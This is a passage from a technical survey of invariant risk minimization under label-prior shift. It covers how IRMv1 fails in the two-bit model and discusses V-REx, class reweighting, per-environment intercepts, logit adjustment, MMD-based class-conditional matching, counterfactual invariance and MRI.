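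| Test accuracy | 42.5% | 10% | 75% |

The IRMv1 predictor is close to the pooled one. The main difference is the output at X1 = −1, X2 = +1, which falls from 0.45 to just below zero. This change raises the average loss by only 0.006 and, together with small changes to the other outputs, brings both gradients to zero within rounding error. X1 · log 3 also has no penalty, so the objective differs between the two only in the risk term, which is much lower for the predictor that uses X2.

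A spurious feature can avoid the penalty here because the class frequencies hide its instability. In environment 1, 90% of the examples are positive and X2 is wrong 10% of the time. In environment 2, 90% are negative and X2 is wrong 20% of the time. Most positives therefore come from environment 1 and most negatives from environment 2, so in the pooled data X2 is wrong for 11% of positives and 19% of negatives. A stable feature that is more accurate on positives than on negatives could show much the same pattern. With balanced classes, half of each class would come from each environment, and the change in X2's reliability would be visible within both classes.

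The gradients show the same effect. In environment 1 the class gradients are 0.010 for positives and −0.089 for negatives. The predictor's scale is wrong for the negatives, but they make up only a tenth of the data, so the weighted contributions are 0.009 and −0.009, which cancel. In environment 2 the class gradients are 0.150 and −0.017, but positives are now the smaller class, so the contributions are 0.015 and −0.015. An error in a rare class can thus offset a much smaller error in a common one. This cancellation is also easier to achieve because the predictor has four adjustable outputs and two environments impose only two equations on them.

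This calculation does not explain the result of training on all four environments, because the same predictor's gradients in the third and fourth are 0.040 and −0.105, which are not close to zero. The paper also defines γ as the probability that Y = −1, and on that reading the gradients in the first two environments are −0.079 and 0.133. The near-perfect cancellation on the other reading may be a clue to how the authors obtained the outputs, but it could be a coincidence.

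In fact, a zero penalty in all four environments would exclude this predictor. For any fixed f, the gradient in the two-bit model has the form

G = A + Bπ + Cβ + Dπβ.

The four environments differ enough in π and β that G can be zero in all of them only if A, B, C and D are all zero, under either reading of γ. This requirement splits into two identical conditions, one for inputs with X2 = +1 and one for inputs with X2 = −1. In each group, the outputs must be either all X1 · log 3 or all zero. This leaves four predictors, and the one that outputs X1 · log 3 in both groups has the lowest loss.

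With a large enough λ and perfect optimization, IRMv1 should therefore recover the right predictor from the four environments as described. The failure that Wang and Veitch report presumably depends on a detail of the training run. The failure is still a useful warning, because real predictors have far more than four adjustable outputs and there are rarely enough environments to determine them all.

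### Failures with balanced classes

IRMv1 can also prefer a spurious feature when the class prior never changes. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this in the balanced two-bit model by lowering the error rate of X1, which they call α, from 0.25 to 0.1. The training environments have β = 0.2 and 0.25, so X1 is now the more reliable feature in both. They calculate the squared loss of three predictors:

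| Predictor | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM (0.8 · X1) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM (IRMv1 with unlimited λ) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM relies on X2 even more than pooled training does and has a higher loss when the correlation reverses. Increasing λ strengthens this reliance. Adding training environments does not help as long as β is below 0.28 in all of them.

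Here the penalty accepts too many predictors, for reasons that a little algebra makes clear. Let a be the output when both features are +1 and b the output when X1 = +1 and X2 = −1, and suppose that reversing both features reverses the sign of the output. Under squared error, the gradient is zero at every β if

(1 − α)(a² − a) + α(b² + b) = 0 and (1 − α)(b² − b) + α(a² + a) = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that either a = b or a + b = 1/(1 − 2α). If a = b, the predictor ignores X2. Otherwise, adding the equations gives a² + b² = 1, so the solutions lie where the line a + b = 1/(1 − 2α) crosses the unit circle. The line crosses the circle at two points only if 1/(1 − 2α) is less than √2, which for α below one half means α < 0.1464. At α = 0.1 the solutions are 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. At α = 0.25 the line misses the circle, so these extra predictors don't exist.

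Kamath and colleagues give the same cutoff and a symmetric one at α > 0.8536, where X1 is usually wrong. They found a similar failure under logistic loss at α = 0.05. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) treats these results as evidence of a significant gap between the practical variants and IRM, since the variants select the extra predictors whenever those predictors have lower loss.

This failure is separate from the one caused by prior shift. The extra predictors treat the two classes symmetrically, so their gradient is the same for positive and negative examples. Their penalty is therefore zero at any class prior, and changing the class frequencies neither causes nor fixes the problem.

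The effect is weaker in neural networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with many random settings. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than pooled training at the original error rates, but about the same loss at the error rates from their counterexample. The failure was clearer with an architecture that processed the digit and its colour separately.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found another failure in their model with normally distributed features, where the class prior is also fixed. Under mild conditions, some predictor that uses only the changing features satisfies the invariance requirement and has lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so the risk term favours the wrong solution, as in the two-bit model.

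### Penalties that equalize risk

Another approach compares the risks themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a method called V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the risk across training environments:

minimize over f:  Σ_e R_e(f) + c · Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)).

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. At c = 0 the objective reduces to empirical risk minimization, and a very large c forces the risks to be equal.

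Label-prior shift gives this penalty a simple meaning. Let r₊ and r₋ be the average losses on positive and negative examples. If f uses only stable features, neither changes between environments, and the risk is π_e · r₊ + (1 − π_e) · r₋. The difference in risk between two environments is then

R_e − R_e′ = (π_e − π_e′)(r₊ − r₋).

The overall risk is an average of the two class losses, weighted by the class prior. If the priors differ across environments, equal risks therefore require equal class losses. Typically, the best predictor with this property is the classical minimax rule, which minimizes the worst-case risk when the class prior is unknown. The worst prior puts all the weight on the class with the higher loss. As long as the predictor can lower that loss by raising the other, the worst-case risk is smallest when the two are equal.

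For the medical test above, the balanced log-odds have a loss of 0.526 on the sick and 0.564 on the healthy. Lowering both outputs by about 0.05 makes both losses 0.545. V-REx would therefore also shift the predictor, but by less than IRMv1 and with a clear justification.

Requiring equal risks across enough environments can also remove a spurious feature. In the two-bit model, the risk of a fixed predictor has the same form as the gradient, so a predictor with equal risks in Wang and Veitch's four environments has the same risk at every π and β. That includes π = β = 0.5, where X2 carries no information and the lowest possible loss is 0.562. Only X1 · log 3 attains this loss, so V-REx with a very large c should select that predictor. With just the first two environments, equal risk is a single equation, and many predictors that use X2 satisfy it. The IRMv1 outputs above come close to satisfying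 it, with risks of 0.375 and 0.342.

A predictor with equal risk in every environment can't take advantage of an easier one. At π = 0.9, a classifier on X1 that knows the prior has a loss of 0.277, while the minimax rule stays at 0.562. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes a general version of this problem. Because V-REx does not distinguish a poor fit from noise in the data, it can force equally bad predictions everywhere, even if some examples are less noisy.

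In the paper's experiment on Colored MNIST with class imbalance, V-REx does much better than IRM. But the experiment isn't a clean test of label-prior shift, because it varies how many images show the digits 0–4 and still derives the label from the digit with the usual 25% error rate. The probability of the label given the shape therefore stays fixed, so the exact IRM constraint would not exclude shape, and IRM's poor results must have another cause. V-REx was also unreliable. In a random search over 340 hyperparameter settings at one of the more severe levels of imbalance, V-REx did better than chance in only 4.4% of trials, and IRM never did.

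## Reweighting environments to a common class prior

Label-prior shift breaks IRM because the class prior differs between environments. The most direct fix is to equalize the prior by changing how much each example counts in training. If a disease is more common in some hospitals than in others, for instance, researchers can weight patients so that the disease has the same weighted prevalence in every hospital.

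### Weighting examples by class

Choose a reference prior P_0(Y), such as one half for each class, and multiply the loss of every example in environment e by

P_0(Y) / P_e(Y).

In a hospital where 90% of patients have the disease, each sick patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each healthy patient a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The two classes then contribute equally, and the mix of symptoms within each class doesn't change. Reweighted IRM applies the usual IRM constraint to these weighted risks. Wang and Veitch call this method g-IRM and proved that every representation with class-conditional invariance satisfies its constraint, whatever the reference prior.

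The proof is short. The weighted risk of a classifier w on a representation φ is

E_e[ (P_0(Y) / P_e(Y)) · L(Y, w(φ(X))) ]

= Σ_y P_e(y) · (P_0(y) / P_e(y)) · E_e[ L(y, w(φ(X))) | Y = y ]

= Σ_y P_0(y) · E[ L(y, w(φ(X))) | Y = y ].

The first step splits the average by class, and the second cancels P_e(y). The expected loss within a class depends only on the distribution of φ(X) given that class, which we assumed is the same in every environment. Nothing in the last line depends on e, so all environments have the same risk function and the same optimal classifiers.

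In terms of log-odds, weighting removes the environment's prior and puts the reference prior in its place:

weighted log-odds at h = log-odds at h in e − log [π_e / (1 − π_e)] + log [π_0 / (1 − π_0)].

By Bayes' rule, the first two terms on the right combine to give the log-likelihood ratio. For a binary label, a representation therefore satisfies the exact constraint when each of its values has the same likelihood ratio in every environment where it occurs. This condition is weaker than class-conditional invariance. For example, suppose hospitals use two scanners, one more accurate than the other. The share of patients on each scanner differs between hospitals, but within each hospital it is the same for sick and healthy patients. The distribution of scanner and result within each class then differs between hospitals, but each combination is equally strong evidence in every hospital. Reweighted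 IRM can therefore keep the scanner type, which helps interpret the result.

Reweighting also makes the constant representation feasible again, because the best constant prediction is now the same in every environment. The feasible set is therefore never empty, but it may contain no useful representation.

The reference prior does not affect which representations the exact constraint accepts, but it sets the intercept of the final classifier. A balanced reference gives probabilities that are correct for a balanced population. If a new environment has a different known prior, adding that prior's log-odds to the classifier's logit corrects the probabilities.

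Wang and Veitch note that without that correction, the risk of a predictor built on an invariant representation can grow only in proportion to the change in class frequencies. With two classes and a balanced reference, neither class can become more than twice as common, so the risk in a new environment is at most twice the weighted training risk. Wang and Veitch add that limited label-prior shift seems common in practice, which would make the predictor nearly optimal, but they give no measurements of how common it is.

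### Results on the anticausal two-bit data

Weighting the four training environments to equal class frequencies turns them into the balanced two-bit model. Wang and Veitch trained the reweighted form of IRMv1 on these data under logistic loss and obtained the following outputs:

| | X2 = +1 | X2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = +1 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| X1 = −1 | −1.11 | −1.03 |

The ideal outputs are log 3 and −log 3, or about ±1.10. Changing X2 moves the output by only 0.08, and in opposite directions in the two rows, which looks more like imperfect optimization than a learned shortcut. The output always has the same sign as X1, and the predictor is right 75% of the time in the test environment, where plain IRMv1 reached 42.5%.

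The theorem is better evidence for weighting than this contrast is. With perfect optimization and a large penalty, plain IRMv1 should also have recovered X1 · log 3 from these four environments, so some of the difference may come from the training runs. Weighting also does not fix the failures of IRMv1 that occur with balanced classes.

Weighting solves the problem of unequal error rates. For the balanced log-odds of the medical test, the weighted gradient in every environment equals the gradient at a prior of 0.5, which is zero.

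The weights can apply to the gradient penalty alone or to both the penalty and the risk. Both versions gave the same result in Wang and Veitch's experiments. The versions can differ when λ is moderate, because an unweighted risk term still pulls the predictor towards the class frequencies of the training data.

### When the features cause the label

In their second experiment, Wang and Veitch reversed the arrow between X1 and Y, so Y is a copy of X1 with 25% errors. X2 is still an unreliable copy of Y. The frequency of X1 = +1 is 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 in the four training environments, so the class frequencies also vary, but P(Y | X1) does not.

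The results also reverse. Plain IRMv1 outputs 1.1 when X1 = +1 and −1.1 when X1 = −1, whatever the value of X2. Reweighted IRMv1 outputs 0 for all four inputs, so it ignores X1, even though X1 predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment.

To see why, take the environment where P(X1 = +1) = 0.9. Positive labels make up 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the data. X1 matches the label for 0.675/0.7 = 96.4% of the positives but only 0.075/0.3 = 25% of the negatives. In the original data these average to 75%, because positives are more common. Equal weights for the two classes give (0.964 + 0.25)/2 = 0.607. If P(X1 = +1) = 0.7, the two figures are 87.5% and 56.25%, and their average is 0.719. The table gives the weighted quantities in all four environments:

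| P(X1 = +1) | P(Y = +1) before weighting | Agreement of X1 and Y | P(Y = +1) when X1 = +1 | P(Y = +1) when X1 = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.607 | 0.563 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.719 | 0.667 | 0.182 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.719 | 0.818 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.607 | 0.875 | 0.438 |

Before weighting, the last three columns would be 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 in every row. Weighting therefore makes X1 unstable and less informative. Wang and Veitch attribute the failure to the change in agreement, but the posteriors vary even more. The first and last environments have the same agreement, yet the probability of a positive label when X1 = +1 is 0.563 in one and 0.875 in the other.

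The gradient penalty then eliminates X1. Among predictors of the form c · X1, the only nonzero c with a zero gradient is 0.44 at an agreement of 0.607 and 0.94 at 0.719, so no nonzero c works for both. The zero function is the only function of X1 alone, symmetric or not, whose gradient is zero in all four environments.

The log-odds formula applies to both experiments. Weighting subtracts the prior log-odds of the label. In the anticausal case, the posterior contains that term, so the subtraction removes it. When X1 causes Y, the posterior given X1 doesn't contain the term, so the subtraction introduces a dependence on the prior.

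Researchers who combine class balancing with IRM implicitly assume a causal direction. Many treat balancing as a harmless training aid, and Wang and Veitch report that IRM users routinely standardize class frequencies, often without documenting it. A published "IRM" result may therefore come from IRM with or without balancing, and the two methods suit opposite causal structures.

In a causal problem, the weights should be based on the features that cause the label. In the second experiment, weights of P_0(X1)/P_e(X1), with the same P_0 for every environment, would equalize the frequency of X1 and leave P(Y | X1) at 0.75. The class frequencies would then be equal too. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) studies this situation, using the example of hospitals that treat different proportions of smokers, and argues that the weights must account for the density of the invariant features. This is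 harder than counting labels because a learner usually does not know in advance which features are invariant.

A related method weights examples by P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y, Z) to balance the label jointly with a known spurious factor Z, such as the background of a photograph. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) tested it in both causal directions in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. Their anticausal task was classifying handwritten digits with red or blue noise added to the top of each image. Balancing raised accuracy from 71.7% to 88.0% on data where colour and label were unrelated.

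Their causal task was to predict from the text of an Amazon review whether readers found it helpful, with artificial word endings as the spurious factor. The jointly balanced model was 57.4% accurate on its own training distribution, compared with 65.8% for a model trained with balanced classes only. This comparison exaggerates the accuracy lost to joint balancing, because the second model could still exploit the word endings. On data where the endings were uninformative, the jointly balanced model did slightly better, at 58.3% against 55.8%.

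Schrouff and colleagues found stronger evidence when they trained models with an added penalty on dependence between the prediction and Z. At similar penalty strengths, models trained on the original reviews outperformed those trained on the balanced ones. Their explanation resembles the two-bit case: in a causal task, balancing creates an association between Z and the stable part of the text, so a penalty meant to remove Z also removes useful information. They conclude that balancing should not be a default.

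### A separate intercept for each environment

Under label-prior shift, the log-odds in different environments differ only by a constant, so another repair is to give each environment its own intercept. The model learns one function f for all environments, and training uses the prediction

f(X) + b_e, where b_e = log [π_e / (1 − π_e)].

The intercept b_e supplies the prior, so f learns the log-likelihood ratio. If φ is class-conditionally invariant, the same f is optimal in every environment. With unlimited data and an unrestricted f, exactly the same representations satisfy this version of the constraint and reweighted IRM. In IRMv1, the multiplier should apply only to f, giving w · f(X) + b_e. The gradient is then zero at every class prior for both X1 · log 3 and the balanced log-odds of the medical test.

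Researchers who work on rare classes use the same idea and call it logit adjustment. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) gives two versions for problems with many classes. One trains the model normally and then subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its score. The other adds this term during training and omits it at prediction time. Both are designed to minimize the average of the per-class error rates, so class frequencies don't affect the ideal predictor. On a large collection of species photographs, this average fell from 38.7% with ordinary training to 34.0% with the first version and 33.6% with the second.

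Menon and colleagues use one set of class frequencies for the whole training set because their data come from a single source. Extending the method to IRM means replacing these with each environment's own frequencies. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the adjusted loss requires P(X | Y) to be the same in training and test data. Weighting relies on the same causal assumption.

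An intercept has a practical advantage over weighting in large neural networks. Menon and colleagues explain that weighting has little effect when a model can fit the training data perfectly, because a solution with zero loss remains optimal under any weights. An intercept changes the margin by which the model must separate a rare class from a common one. It only partly fixes IRMv1, however, because the gradient penalty almost vanishes once the model classifies every training example with great confidence.

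Applying both corrections in full is a mistake because weighting to a balanced reference already reduces the log-odds to the log-likelihood ratio. Adding b_e would then make f equal the log-likelihood ratio minus b_e, which brings the class prior back with the opposite sign. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports an image experiment in which logit adjustment reached 47.2% accuracy and class-balanced sampling 45.8%, but the two together reached only 45.0%. Adding class-balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%.

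Weighting and an intercept can also be combined. Menon and colleagues prove that for any positive numbers δ_y, one per class, a weight of δ_y/P(y) combined with an added term of log δ_y gives the right result. Setting every δ_y to 1 gives pure weighting, and setting δ_y to P(y) gives a pure intercept. Setting δ_y to the square root of P(y) is a compromise that gives a class making up 1% of the data a weight of 10, compared with 100 under pure weighting.

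So far the class counts have fixed b_e, but it could instead be learned freely in each environment. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) gives one reason not to rely on the counts, since a trained network's predictions may reflect a different prior. Its method corrects for the model's average predicted probability of each class, and it improved existing models by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points on two image benchmarks with many rare classes.

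For IRM, the more important benefit of a free intercept is that it works in both two-bit experiments. The learned intercepts follow the class priors when Y causes X1 and are zero in every environment when X1 causes Y. In both cases f can equal X1 · log 3, so training no longer requires knowing the causal direction. X2 still fails the constraint because a change in β alters the size of X2's effect on the log-odds, which no intercept can offset.

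At prediction time, a new environment also needs an intercept, which again depends on the causal direction. It is the same as in training if the problem is causal, but in the anticausal case it is the log-odds of the new class prior, which may need to be estimated.

A free intercept also allows some features that a fixed one would exclude. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 50% of healthy ones in one hospital, and for 50% and 10% in another that uses a stricter threshold. If both hospitals have the same class prior, the odds of disease after either result are 2.8 times as high in the second as in the first, so a change of intercept accounts for the entire difference. A third hospital with its own threshold would need an intercept that cannot be calculated from its class prior alone.

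### Rare and missing classes

Weighting can reduce the effective sample size. With a balanced reference, n weighted examples are equivalent to about 4π_e(1 − π_e) · n unweighted ones, which is n divided by the average squared weight. An environment with 10,000 patients, of whom 1% are sick, has an effective sample size of about 400. The 100 sick patients each have a weight of 50 and together carry half of the total weight in the risk.

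The noise matters more for IRMv1 than for ordinary training because the penalty squares the gradient, so random errors cannot cancel. In that environment, the true gradient for X1 · log 3 is zero, but sampling noise alone gives an average squared gradient of about 0.0006. With λ = 10⁶, the resulting penalty is about 570, compared with 23 without weights. The zero predictor has a gradient of exactly zero in any sample, so a large λ can push training towards it.

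Capping the weights reduces the noise but leaves some of the prior shift in place. If the sick patients' weights in this example were capped at 10, they would make up about 17% of the weighted data instead of 50%. It is often better to choose a reference prior close to those of the environments. If two hospitals have disease rates of 1% and 3%, a reference of 2% gives the sick patients weights of 2 and 0.67, and reduces the effective sample size by about 1% at most. The theorem holds for any reference, so the classes need not be balanced.

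If a class is missing from an environment, its weight is undefined, and the data contain no information about what that class looks like there. With two classes, such an environment can't contribute to the constraint, because its best classifier always predicts the one label that occurs. With more classes, an intercept handles the missing class more naturally than a weight, because the logarithm of a zero frequency is minus infinity, which removes the class from the comparison in that environment. For example, a collection with cats and dogs but no horses can still be used to test whether the evidence that separates cats from dogs is stable.

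### Text data with constant class frequencies

Experiments with constant class frequencies show how IRM performs on real data when no reweighting is needed. The broadest set, from Grunenwald and colleagues, uses three text datasets, all with balanced classes. The anticausal task is to classify films by genre. The other two tasks, which they treat as causal, are to predict whether a book review is helpful and which of four topics a news article covers. They used a frozen DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to convert each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on top. Ordinary training and IRMv1 therefore had the same features and the same adjustable parameters.

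They added shortcuts to the texts in three ways:

- A label-generated shortcut is a word, inserted throughout the text, that matches the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- A confounded shortcut reflects a hidden variable that also influences the label, with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other.
- A selection shortcut arises from keeping mostly texts in which some existing feature happens to agree with the label.

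When the shortcuts were reversed in the test data, IRMv1 was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The gains ranged from 6.9 percentage points for the confounded shortcut in the film-genre task to 58.1 points for the label-generated shortcut in the same task. On data resembling the training environments, IRMv1 was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate because it did not use shortcuts that still worked there.

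These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by comparing accuracy on reversed data, which a practitioner would not have. In that search, which averaged over several shortcut strengths, ordinary training beat every version of IRMv1 on the confounded shortcut, on all three datasets and at all four label-noise levels. The advantage for that shortcut may therefore depend on its strength.

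The paper limits its anticausal claim to constant class frequencies. The two causal tasks do not test the harm that balancing can do, since both training environments come from the same corpus and differ only in the shortcut. The features that cause the label therefore do not shift, and equal class frequencies leave P(Y | X) for those features unchanged across environments.

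## Matching features within each class

Reweighted IRM tests a representation through the classifiers built on it. A more direct fix is to enforce class-conditional invariance on the features themselves. The features of patients with a disease should then have the same distribution at every hospital, and so should the features of patients without it, even if the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others.

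### Counterfactual invariance

The aim is a predictor that a spurious factor cannot influence. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, make this precise. They call the spurious factor Z and write X(z) for the features an example would have had if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

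f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Their anticausal example is a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. The film's genre affects the text but should not affect the prediction, so replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, should not change the predicted rating.

Real data contain only one version of each review, so nobody can check this definition directly. The causal graph implies a weaker condition that a learner can check. In an anticausal problem, the label and Z both influence the features. They may also be associated with each other, for instance because fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror films. Some part of the features is unaffected by Z, and its only connection with Z runs through the label. Once the label is fixed, Z gives no further information about that part. Veitch and colleagues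 prove that every counterfactually invariant predictor in an anticausal problem satisfies

f(X) ⟂ Z | Y,

which means that f(X) and Z are independent among examples with the same label. Among five-star reviews, for example, the predicted ratings have the same distribution for comedies as for romances. When Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, fairness researchers call this condition equalized odds.

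Checking the condition requires a record of Z for every example. Wang and Veitch study the harder case in which nobody knows what Z is, and the learner sees only which environment each example came from. Because environments in their model differ only in the hidden variable behind the label and Z, the environment can affect the stable part of the features only by way of the label. It follows that a counterfactually invariant representation satisfies

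φ(X) ⟂ E | Y,

where E is the environment treated as a random variable. This is class-conditional invariance in different notation. The price of not recording Z is that the learner needs several environments, whereas Veitch and colleagues can work with a single dataset.

Both conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance, but neither is sufficient. Veitch and colleagues point out that counterfactual invariance must hold for each example, whereas independence only constrains distributions. Suppose an output is the product of Z and a fair coin flip, both coded as −1 or +1. The output is +1 half the time whatever Z is, yet changing Z reverses it for every example. The conditions can also fall short if the training data lack some values of Z, or if a variable missing from the graph influences both Z and the features. When only the environments are known, colour would pass the test if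 it matched the label equally often in every training environment, but it could still fail in a new one.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, in an anticausal problem, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training risk has the lowest risk among such predictors in any new environment with the same causal structure and class frequencies. This guarantee does not cover label-prior shift. They hold the class frequencies fixed because a change in them affects the risk even when no spurious association exists.

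### Measuring the difference between environments

The usual way to enforce the condition is to add a penalty to the risk:

minimize over φ and w:  Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ) + λ · Σ_y Σ_{e<e′} D( P_e(φ(X) | Y = y), P_e′(φ(X) | Y = y) ).

D measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are equal. The penalty compares every pair of environments separately within each class, so for a fixed representation its value does not depend on the class priors.

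Dividing φ by 1,000 and multiplying the weights in w by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but can shrink the penalty almost to nothing. Veitch and colleagues apply the penalty to the final output f(X), which avoids the problem because the loss determines the scale of the output.

For D they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a function k, called a kernel, that measures the similarity of two points. Its square is

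MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2 · E[k(u, v)],

where u and u′ are independent draws from P, and v and v′ are independent draws from Q. If P and Q are the same, a draw from one is on average as similar to a draw from the other as two draws from the same distribution are to each other, and the three terms cancel. With the kernel k(u, v) = u · v, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two means. With a Gaussian kernel, such as exp(−‖u − v‖²/2), it is zero only if the entire distributions agree.

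Matching the mean of each feature within each class can miss changes in how the features vary together. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability in both classes, but their product equals the label in 90% of examples in one environment and 20% in another. Every class mean is zero in both environments, so a penalty on differences in those means is also zero, but a flexible classifier can still compute the product and rely on it. A penalty that applies a Gaussian kernel to the two features together would detect the change, as would a penalty on the mean of the classifier's output.

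An adversary can be used instead of a kernel. For each class, a second network is trained to predict the environment from φ(X), while φ is trained to make this impossible. Wang and Veitch cite the conditional adversarial networks of Li and colleagues (2018) as an example of class-conditional matching. The adversary's accuracy can be misleading when the priors differ. If two environments are the same size and have priors of 0.9 and 0.1, then 90% of the positive examples come from the first. An adversary that always guesses the first environment is 90% accurate on the positives without using the features. In the two-bit model, the best guess would be the same even given X2. The adversary's loss should therefore weight the environments equally within each class, or at least reward accurate probabilities.

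Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen need no environment labels. As Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, describe it, their method uses groups of examples that share an identifier but differ in style, such as several photographs of one person in different lighting. It penalizes the variance of the prediction within each group:

E[ Var( f(X) | Y, ID ) ].

Suppose two records of the same patient share Y and X1, but X2 is drawn again for each record. For the predictor a · X1 + b · X2, the variance within a group is 4β(1 − β) · b², or 0.36 · b² when β = 0.1. The penalty discourages the use of X2 even in a single environment, where an environment-based penalty would not help because there are no other environments to compare.

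Data augmentation creates such groups artificially, by rotating an image or changing its brightness and requiring the same representation for both versions. Wang and Veitch prove that this recovers the best counterfactually invariant predictor, in both causal and anticausal problems, if the changes never affect the label's true signal and cover every value of Z. Few real augmentations meet both conditions. Changing a bird's colour in a photograph may make it look like another species, and nobody can list every way in which clinics differ.

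### The penalty in the two-bit model

The high-prior and low-prior environments used earlier have π = 0.9 with β = 0.1 and π = 0.1 with β = 0.2. The class means of the two features are:

| | High-prior environment | Low-prior environment |
|---|---|---|
| X1 among positives | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1 among negatives | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| X2 among positives | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| X2 among negatives | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Within each class, the means of X1 agree exactly, even though no representation built on X1 satisfies IRM's exact constraint here. The means of X2 differ by 0.2. The squared MMD for X2 in each class is 0.04 with the kernel u · v and about 0.017 with the Gaussian kernel above. For X1, it is zero with both kernels.

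Matching the average output within each class is enough to remove X2 completely, even from a predictor that combines the features in an arbitrary way. Let a be the change in the output when X2 goes from −1 to +1 while X1 = +1, and b the same change while X1 = −1. The average output is the same in both environments for both classes only if

0.75a + 0.25b = 0 and 0.25a + 0.75b = 0.

For any pair of class priors, the only solution is a = b = 0, so the predictor must ignore X2. The IRMv1 penalty, by contrast, can be zero in these two environments for a predictor that depends heavily on X2. The outputs that Wang and Veitch obtained from IRMv1 have a = 3.46 and b = 3.11. Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the average output differs by 0.34 among positives and 0.32 among negatives, which a within-class penalty would detect.

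With X2 gone, the risk term determines the rest of the predictor. Under logistic loss, training on the two environments with equal weight gives X1 · log 3, with no intercept because their priors average 0.5. If the priors were 0.9 and 0.7, the average would be 0.8 and training would add log 4 to every output. Adding a constant to every output leaves the differences between environments unchanged, so the penalty does not affect the intercept. The predictor therefore still needs the intercept correction for a new class prior.

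Rare classes make the penalty noisy. A training batch with 100 examples from each environment has about 90 positives from one and 10 from the other. Among these positives, sampling error alone produces an average squared difference in means of about 0.083 for X1, which is twice the true value of 0.04 for X2. An unbiased estimator of the MMD removes this excess on average, but its estimates still vary a lot between batches. A learner that estimates the penalty from small batches, as is usual with neural networks, may need to sample each class equally for the penalty term.

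### Matching one average for both classes

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, arrive at within-class averages from a different direction. IRM requires E_e[Y | f(X)] to be the same in every environment. They swap the roles of the label and the prediction and require instead that

E_e[ f(X) | Y ] be the same in every environment.

Huh and Baidya call this condition MRI, for "mirror reflected IRM". The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the average product E_e[f(X) · Y] be the same in every environment. This constraint is simpler than the IRMv1 penalty because it is linear in f. For a linear predictor with squared loss, the problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature from a linear predictor if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and the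 environments differ in sufficiently varied ways.

The proof assumes that the class prior is constant, and MRI-v1 can fail badly without that assumption. With labels of −1 and +1, the average product is

π_e · (mean output among positives) − (1 − π_e) · (mean output among negatives).

The average product that MRI-v1 matches combines the two class means with weights that change with the prior. In the two-bit environments above, the predictor X2 − 0.125 has an average product of 0.7 in both, so MRI-v1 accepts it. Its mean among positives is 0.675 in one environment and 0.475 in the other, so matching each class separately would exclude it. MRI-v1 would usually reject the predictor too if there were a third environment, but the full MRI condition excludes it with only two.

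MRI-v1 can also reject a stable feature. The earlier medical test with unequal error rates has the same class means in both environments, but its average product is 0.74 at π = 0.9 and 0.26 at π = 0.1. The full MRI condition therefore suits label-prior shift, but the practical version does not unless the examples are first weighted to a common prior.

Huh and Baidya's experiments keep the class frequencies fixed. They compare each method with an oracle trained on data where the spurious feature carries no information. In one task, the stable feature is the orientation of a coarse wave pattern and the spurious feature is the orientation of a fine one. MRI-v1 reached 86% test accuracy, the same as the oracle, compared with 77% for IRMv1 and 50% for ordinary training.

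With the augmented Lagrangian method as the optimizer, accuracy on Colored MNIST was 65% for MRI-v1, 66% for IRMv1 and 74% for the oracle. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 fell to 23%, while MRI-v1 fell only slightly, to 63%, so much of IRMv1's poor reputation on this problem may be due to optimization. On two collections of real photographs, neither method clearly improved on ordinary training. Huh and Baidya attribute this to the images barely overlapping between environments, which leaves few comparable examples to match.

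### Linear models with an unlabelled target

Chen and Bühlmann analyse learning from several labelled source environments and unlabelled data from the target environment. Their theory covers regression with linear structural equations, and they test classification by experiment. The theory relies on conditionally invariant components, which are features, or combinations of features, whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment.

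The conditional invariance penalty (CIP) finds such components by matching distributions within each label value across the source environments. A simplified model shows what it requires. Let each feature be

X_j = b_j · Y + a_{j,e} + noise,

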